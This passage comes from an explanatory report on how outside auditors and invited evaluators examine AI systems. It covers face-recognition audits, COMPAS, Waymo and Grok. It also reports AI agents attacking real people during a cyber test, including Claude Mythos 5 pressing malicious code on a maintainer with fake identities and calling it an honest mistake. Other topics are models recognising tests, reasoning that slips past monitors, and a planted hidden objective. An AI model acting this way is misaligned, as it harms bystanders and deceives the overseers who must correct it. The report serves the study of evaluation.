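- They ask real users to donate records of what a system showed them.
- They match a system's past predictions with public records of what happened later.
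- Researchers at a site that uses a product, such as a hospital, compare its predictions with the site's own records.

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that data from real people are more realistic than data from simulated ones. WildChat, the public collection of conversations that OpenAI's researchers used in place of private logs, is one source. But people who choose to donate their data may differ from other users.

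Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) shows a strength and a limit of audits that rely on volunteers. More than 37,000 people installed a browser extension that let them report videos they wished they had not seen, and they sent in 3,362 reports. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the reported videos, and reports were 60% more frequent in countries where English is not a primary language. Volunteers could identify videos they regretted watching, which simulated accounts cannot do. But because the volunteers decided what to report, Mozilla could not work out how often ordinary viewers had the same experience.

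Company testers might easily miss failures in languages they don't speak. Longpre (2025) points out in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that AI systems reach about a billion people who speak many languages, and that internal teams probably lack a fluent speaker of each. Outsiders can also include doctors, lawyers and others with expertise that a company's testers lack.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

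Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, run by the Chinese company Megvii.

Two existing sets of test photographs were about 80% and 86% light-skinned, so a service that classifies people's sex from photographs could do well on them while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, labelled each person by sex and skin type, and tested commercial services on them. The services were right 88% to 94% of the time overall. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

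Lower-quality photographs from some countries could have caused the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament has members with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern there.

Any of the three companies could have run this test, since they had the software and the photographs were on public websites. The audit therefore supports only the weak claim, which is about how people carry out the checks today. Buolamwini had a personal reason to look, and she and Gebru could rank the competing companies' software on the same photographs, which made the results harder to dismiss as a limit of the technology.

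In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
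| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named pushed companies to improve, but nobody had tested those two earlier, so they may have improved as well. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use. IBM had measured an error rate of about 3.5% when it tested its new version on a similar set, far below the 17% that the outsiders measured.

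Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had not tested the current version of its service, and that labelling a face is a different task from recognising whose it is. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its service. Both decisions came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were probably only part of the reason.

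### COMPAS and the choice of a standard

ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, used public records instead of test inputs. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who had faced new charges within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
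|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica stressed the false alarms, which were almost twice as common for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, argued that the tool was calibrated because Black and white defendants rated higher risk reoffended at similar rates, 63% and 59%. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an auditing tool, AVOIR, that confirms each side's claim under that side's definition of fairness.

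The two standards conflict for a mathematical reason, which Chouldechova set out in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let $b$ be the share of a group who reoffend, $v$ the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and $m$ the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk. The false alarm rate is then

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

Suppose a developer made the tool equally good for both groups on the other two measures, with $v = 60\%$ and $m = 35\%$. With the reoffending rates from Broward County, the false alarm rate would still be about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes, at least one of the three measures must differ between the groups, and a larger sample would not help anyone decide which.

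Northpointe could have calculated the false alarm rates itself, because the court records were public. ProPublica made the effort to match those records with the scores, and it judged the product by a different measure from the company's. So this case also supports the weak claim.

Outsiders make mistakes too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders it should have excluded under its two-year window. This inflated the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%, though it barely changed the false alarm rates. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, which operators seldom do. New charges are also an imperfect measure of new crimes, since police do not catch everyone and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely.

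Two months after the investigation, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could continue to consider COMPAS scores, provided that they received written warnings about the tool's limits. The dispute had a larger effect on research, prompting years of work on which definitions of fairness a system can satisfy at the same time.

### The Epic sepsis model in one hospital

Epic, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. The company gave it a score of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model rates a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it.

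In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital, an Epic customer. They were outsiders to the developer but not to the hospital. They compared the model's output with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63.

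At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors and nurses would have had to check about eight patients to find each real case.

Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital should do before it relies on the model. Epic and the researchers had also defined sepsis and its onset differently, which explains part of the gap between their scores. The researchers studied only one hospital, and Lyons and colleagues (2023) later found that the model's performance varied considerably among nine hospitals in a single network. Any single figure, whether from Epic or from Michigan, is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital.

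In 2022, Epic changed its definition of sepsis onset and began to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Another Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), indicated that the original model had partly been detecting doctors' own suspicions, because some of its inputs reflected what doctors had already done, such as ordering tests. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act, the model did no better than chance.

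This case comes closer to supporting the strong claim that some failures cannot be seen from a given position. Epic might have noticed how much the model relied on doctors' actions if it had studied its original data more carefully. But it could not know how the model would perform at a hospital whose patient records it did not have. That obstacle was a lack of access, though, which a hospital could remove by sharing its results.

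### Waymo and the Austin school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) extended. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch and fine drivers who don't, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In late 2025, the cameras also served as an unplanned audit of Waymo's driverless taxis in the city.

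We can reconstruct who knew what from documents by all three parties. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the regulator's reasons for stepping in, and Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) contains the school district's complaint. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* covers the earlier letters.

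| 2025 | Waymo | Austin school district | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Releases software with the fault; most cars get it in mid-September | School year begins, with cameras running | |
| September 22 | Its monitoring picks up the first event it later traces to the fault | | |
| October 17 | Investigates a rise in such events during October | | Opens an investigation after a news report from Atlanta |
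| October 29–30 | Decides on an urgent fix | Writes to Waymo about its violations, 12 by then | |
| November 5–17 | Tells the district about software updates, and installs the fix across its fleet | Records more violations, the last on November 14 | |
| November 20–24 | | Reports 19 violations and demands that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours | Asks Waymo whether it will pause and whether it plans a recall |
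| December 2–10 | Decides on a recall and files it | | Demands detailed records |

The cause was an interaction between two features. Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and the software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, so they drove on. A test before release could have included this situation, because it involves routine school bus behavior.

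Waymo found the fault before the district found it on video. Waymo's monitoring flagged an event in September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The district had the video but no reason to search it for Waymo cars until the Atlanta case made the news. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's bus drivers had not mentioned any violations. The regulator also learned of the problem from the media, and its opening file lists no reports from the manufacturer. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the regulator reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

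The district contributed a count of violations that Waymo did not control, and its people had a strong motive to keep counting. Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo's letter of November 5, and in one of them a student was still in the road. The district's conclusion that the updates were not working was premature. The fix did not reach every car until November 17, and the latest violation on the list was from November 14, so the district could not tell whether the fix had failed or was still being rolled out.

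Four days after the district's letter, Tanya Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, cited the district's count of 19 incidents in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and asked about a recall. Waymo decided on one eight days later. The order of events suggests that the letter mattered, although Waymo might have recalled the software anyway.

Later violations were harder to blame on the rollout. In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours around seven buses in a district parking lot. School Transportation News quotes the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January.

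One of these had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus on January 12. The car then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

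An operator that labeled such encounters from its assistants' answers would probably have logged this one as normal, but the camera on the bus recorded the extended stop arm. Waymo's car had cameras too, so a reviewer who watched the video could have caught the mistake. Waymo held nearly all the evidence needed to find these failures, which again supports the weak claim.

The regulator is still investigating whether the fix was adequate. It opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted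 Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The district cannot calculate a failure rate from either the 19 violations or the 24, because it does not know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus and behaved properly. NHTSA demanded that figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's claim that the updated cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, but nobody outside the company can check this without that figure.

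The claim is plausible. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and late November, and Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. On January 12, five human drivers passed the same bus. But the district was asking for a guarantee that the cars would obey the law. A car could do better than the average driver and still fail that standard, and a software fault, unlike one driver's carelessness, can repeat across a whole fleet.

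### Counting Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking it to edit photographs of women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

The first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. It covered 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1, collected without filtering for content and classified by one of Google's Gemini models. About 53% showed people in minimal attire such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those were women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

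Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. Much of the harm depended on who was asking and whose photograph they were using. The posts showed both, while someone testing Grok by typing requests into it would see only the image.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson made their own count for the New York Times soon afterwards, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Their article, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), describes both counts.

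| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates | December 25 – January 1 | January 1–7 | December 29 – January 8 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | About 3 million |

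These figures differ because the groups covered different dates and, more importantly, counted different things, and because the Times deliberately chose a cautious estimate. Chance cannot explain the differences, since a random sample of 20,000 images gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point on a figure of 65%. All three figures still support the conclusion that a very large share of what Grok posted was sexualised.

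The figures for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH extrapolated this to about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In a sample of the same size, Bouchaud identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. Age is hard to judge from a picture, and the two samples differed in dates and definitions, so the true total could lie well outside CCDH's range.

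xAI could have produced better figures than any of these groups. It had every request and every image, including private ones, and the volume alone was a warning, since Grok went from about 312,000 images in one nine-day period to more than 4.4 million in the next. Nor did anyone need a clever trick to get past its safeguards, because Grok complied with plain requests. Musk himself had drawn attention to the feature on December 31 by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini. Of all the cases here, this is the clearest one of an operator that lacked a motive to look, or to act on what it could see, and not one that lacked evidence.

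On January 8, X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying users, and a week later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics measured again, and its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. Several governments had opened investigations by then, so we can't separate the effect of AI Forensics' counts from that of the wider outcry.

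### Access, law and updates

The restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's own website and app, where images are private by default. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations from the website and app and found that most contained nudity or sexual activity, but it could not say what share of all private use these conversations represented. If an operator moves a feature from a public feed to a private app, outside auditors may see fewer failures even if just as many occur.

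Black-box access also limits what auditors can explain. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the services' errors but not trace them to particular training data. The Austin district knew that cars were passing its buses, but only Waymo could discover that a change to its prediction software was the cause. The regulator could go further than the district because the law let it demand video, internal analyses and design changes, with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for refusing. Diakopoulos argues that audits provide information others can act on, as the cameras in Austin did for the regulator, but do not themselves hold anyone to account.

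Some operators resist being audited. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when the group published its Grok count. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform. A small organisation might drop a project to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, even one it would win. Longpre notes that people who report flaws in AI models lack the legal protection that security researchers often have.

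Even an unobstructed audit can go out of date quickly. *Gender Shades* tested the three services in the spring of 2017 and appeared in February 2018, and within months all three companies had replaced the versions it described. Auditors can update their findings by repeating the audit, but they need the same access each time. ProPublica, for example, needed the Broward County sheriff's office to release the COMPAS scores, while AI Forensics could repeat its count within two weeks because Grok was still posting its images publicly.

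## What invited evaluators find with the developer's access

A developer can give outside evaluators material that field auditors lack, such as the model's weights, its written reasoning, a version with the safeguards switched off, or records of what has gone wrong inside the company. But the developer also chooses whom to invite and what to show them. How useful this is depends on what the extra access reveals and whether the evaluators remain free to report it.

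### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known controlled test of such access, an auditing game. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about its training to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents that described reward models as having odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for satisfying some of those preferences. The model also satisfied others that it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of satisfying reward models' preferences, regardless of what the user wanted.

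All three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts.

This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it first appears, because only one team went without it. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game cannot show which of the two mattered. The training data also contained documents that described the flaw in plain English. A developer who accidentally gives a model a bad objective will probably leave no such documents for an auditor to find.

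In a follow-up, the researchers found that the model was much less guarded when they made it write the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. An auditor can do this without the weights, but needs more control over the prompt format than companies usually give customers.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that had another model write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. Results on a benchmark like this depend on the investigator's skill with a tool as well as the access the tool requires, and human experts might make better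 use of the same access.

The agent also found hidden behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from documents than in those that had learned them from examples. The model in the original game had learned about reward models from documents, so the three winning teams may have had a fairly easy case. How much access helps seems to depend on the failure, as with the small classifiers in the study by Goyal, Cen and Ho.

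### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results that August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other but did not share its model weights. The access was not especially deep, but the testers were unusually skilled and had tests that no outsider had.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report in which a developer normally describes its safety tests, so this was new information for the public. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most of Anthropic's alignment tests.

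OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions in its tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes. The Claude models were also somewhat easier to trick into answering harmful requests, for example by putting the request in the past tense. Anthropic's system card for the two models had concentrated on misuse, alignment and dangerous capabilities, and did not report how often they declined factual questions.

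Either company could have run the other's tests if it had thought of them, so the exercise supports only the weak claim. The results also came late, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. And a company's tests may suit its own models best, because its engineers have spent months adjusting the tests and models to each other.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, a month after the model's release. Anthropic let AISI, unlike ordinary customers, switch off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. AISI also gave the model open internet access to measure the most it could do.

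UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on a task to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Its *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

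In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public had become suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment. When people challenged the submission, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

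UK AISI found no resulting harm, but volunteers had unknowingly become part of a government safety test and had to defend their project against it. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI concedes that in several cases the agent's attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

The test itself had faults. In some runs, incorrect instructions prohibited the intended solution, so the model had reason to think only a forbidden route could work. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But it also took unsanctioned actions in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI gave the agents no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought one necessary for models with safety training.

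One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. The 122 runs were therefore not independent, so the simple formulas for estimating a failure rate don't apply to them. Nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in any other setting.

AISI also discovered the behaviour almost by accident. It had designed the test to measure hacking ability, and nobody was watching for attacks on strangers. The behaviour began on July 25, and the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28. Staff stopped every run within an hour of noticing. AISI has since begun building tools to monitor tests as they run, and it no longer grants internet access by default. That makes tests safer but may make them less realistic.

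### What the replays showed

At first, AISI could not say whether the model had understood that its target was real. To investigate this for the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each version, they either let the model continue the task or stopped it and asked about the situation.

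With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section that told it outright not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A tester who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have concluded that it understood the limits of its task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, often attacking in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

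The model's written reasoning suggests how the gap arises. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited the project's use of an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. It also treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year really was 2026. The researchers found no clearly bad arguments that the maintainer was real, and think this one-sidedness points to motivated reasoning, in which the model favours beliefs that let it finish the task.

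The evaluators could describe this failure using their access to the model's reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded the habit, but they cannot test this without detailed information about the training, which only Anthropic has.

Motivated reasoning also weakens monitoring. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident inside the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. If an operator's monitor and an outside evaluator both rely on that reasoning, they would be prone to miss the same incidents.

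### Whether newer models are safer

The researchers then built 100 other simulated hacking challenges and ran them on eight models. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and examined the reasons models gave when they stopped short of it:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
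| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A result of zero can mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs and might have had a higher rate if it could have continued.

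The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret because later Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would in a real network, since it said in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated.

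### What earlier tests had indicated

AISI's earlier testing had already given warning about Mythos 5, which was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the system card. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, complains in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reported this and other declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

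That earlier result concerned sabotage of research, not attacks on strangers, so nobody could have predicted the July incident from it. But it was a reason to watch the model closely when giving it internet access and removing its safeguards. The evaluators had part of the evidence beforehand and did not change the test enough to account for it.

Anthropic could have run the replays itself before release, since it had the model and its reasoning. The main obstacle was that nobody had thought to look for this behaviour, so this case again supports only the weak claim. Monitoring ordinary users would have been less likely to reveal the behaviour, because their version of the model has the cyber safeguards switched on.

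### Incidents inside developers

Some evaluators examine how a developer's models have behaved inside the company as well as how they behave in tests. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one in February and March and another from August to October. It now recommends that such assessments cover a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

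Incidents during internal use matter because developers often give a model long tasks and access to valuable systems before releasing it. Nobody outside the developer can see those tasks, and a polished test may not reproduce them. But METR warns that training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, so an evaluator cannot assume that fewer incidents mean a better-aligned model.

Suppose a company's agents misbehave 100 times a month, with 50 obvious cases and 50 subtle ones, and its monitors catch 80% of the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones. The company records 45 incidents. It then trains its models not to do what the monitors caught, which removes all the obvious cases but none of the subtle ones. The next month it records 5 incidents. Recorded incidents have fallen by 89%, but misbehaviour has only halved, and the monitors miss 45 of the 50 remaining cases.

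METR also reviews the risk assessments that developers write about their own models, including Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the company had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The model had passed most of the short tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on such subjective judgments.

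An outside reviewer can ask to see the incidents behind a report like this, which are stronger evidence than staff opinion. But the system card also says that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors, so a lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence of safety for it than for its predecessor.

Preparing records for an outsider can reveal failures. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly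 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

METR's request helped uncover the missing incident by giving Anthropic a reason to check whether the records were complete, a check the company's own search had not included. But invited evaluation had also helped cause the problem. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic, and a configuration error had connected those tests to the open internet.

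### An evaluator that declined to give a verdict

Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had three outside groups (AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs) test the model as part of its alignment assessment. Apollo, which specialises in tests for deception, declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Kaplan cites this case as evidence of a blind spot in all behavioural tests.

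Apollo's refusal was more informative than a pass would have been, because good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic released the model anyway, based on its other evidence.

In AISI's tests, described earlier, the same model rarely mentioned being tested unless someone asked. An organisation relying on that count alone might have seen little reason to worry, while one that had hired only Apollo would have had no verdict. Having more than one evaluator seems useful, provided their tests differ.

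Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, then repeated some of its behavioural audits. An evaluator without white-box access cannot do this. Such changes can have side effects, as other researchers found with open models, but they at least give an evaluator something to try before giving up.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would audit models in live use. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real interactions don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, because live samples would show whether a model's good behaviour in tests carries over, but only for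 situations that have already arisen.

### Access and independence

Evaluators need developers to give them access, and developers can favour evaluators who are easy to work with. METR tries to limit the pressure to please developers by refusing payment for its assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It would still lose much of its work if developers stopped cooperating.

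METR lists 15 published model evaluations, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going much further than occasional invitations by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He wanted the companies to improve their models more slowly, and the evaluators would verify that they had done so. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found.

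Chiodo called the proposal "extremely naive", partly because he thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people. He argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because nobody else could properly check the work done in that role. Few organisations outside the largest developers could assemble such a team.

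Putting auditors in the same building would make it easier for them to talk to staff, but Chiodo's main worry is that auditors who have a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks may come to see them as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offered evidence that this has happened at an AI company, but it could plausibly happen even if the auditors took no money.

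The other dispute is about what evaluators could publish. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold things has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since a report that described a working cyberattack in full could cause the harm it warned about. Edwards is more persuasive in arguing that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". "Proprietary" could cover almost anything about how a company trains its models, and readers could not tell from a redacted page whether the company had followed its own rule.

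The Mythos 5 investigation shows that an evaluator can work closely with a developer and still disagree with it in public. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers from each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. The two organizations discussed their findings and published separate reports on the same day. In its report, AISI was more cautious about whether the newer models had really improved. This is only one case, and as part of the British government, AISI depends less on Anthropic's goodwill than a small non-profit would.

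But AISI also had a conflict of interest, because it was investigating an incident that its own decisions had helped to cause. A report that stressed the model's faults would tend to draw attention away from those of the test. AISI published an account of its mistakes, and both organisations have asked METR to review the case independently.

Public evaluators can also come under pressure from their own governments. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News carried in November 2026, officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is a division of the US Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. An evaluator in that position could struggle to publish results the administration would rather not see, even though it may have no reason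 to please a developer.

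## Surveys of how far each check is practised and required

All the cases so far involve systems that somebody examined, so they cannot show how often systems are examined at all. Surveys can help, although most count what organisations publish rather than what they do.

### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly scorecard that academics at Stanford and other universities compile. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, judging each company by its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers assembled the other six from public documents. Six of the indicators bear directly on testing and outside evaluation:

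| What the company disclosed about its flagship model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, published at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
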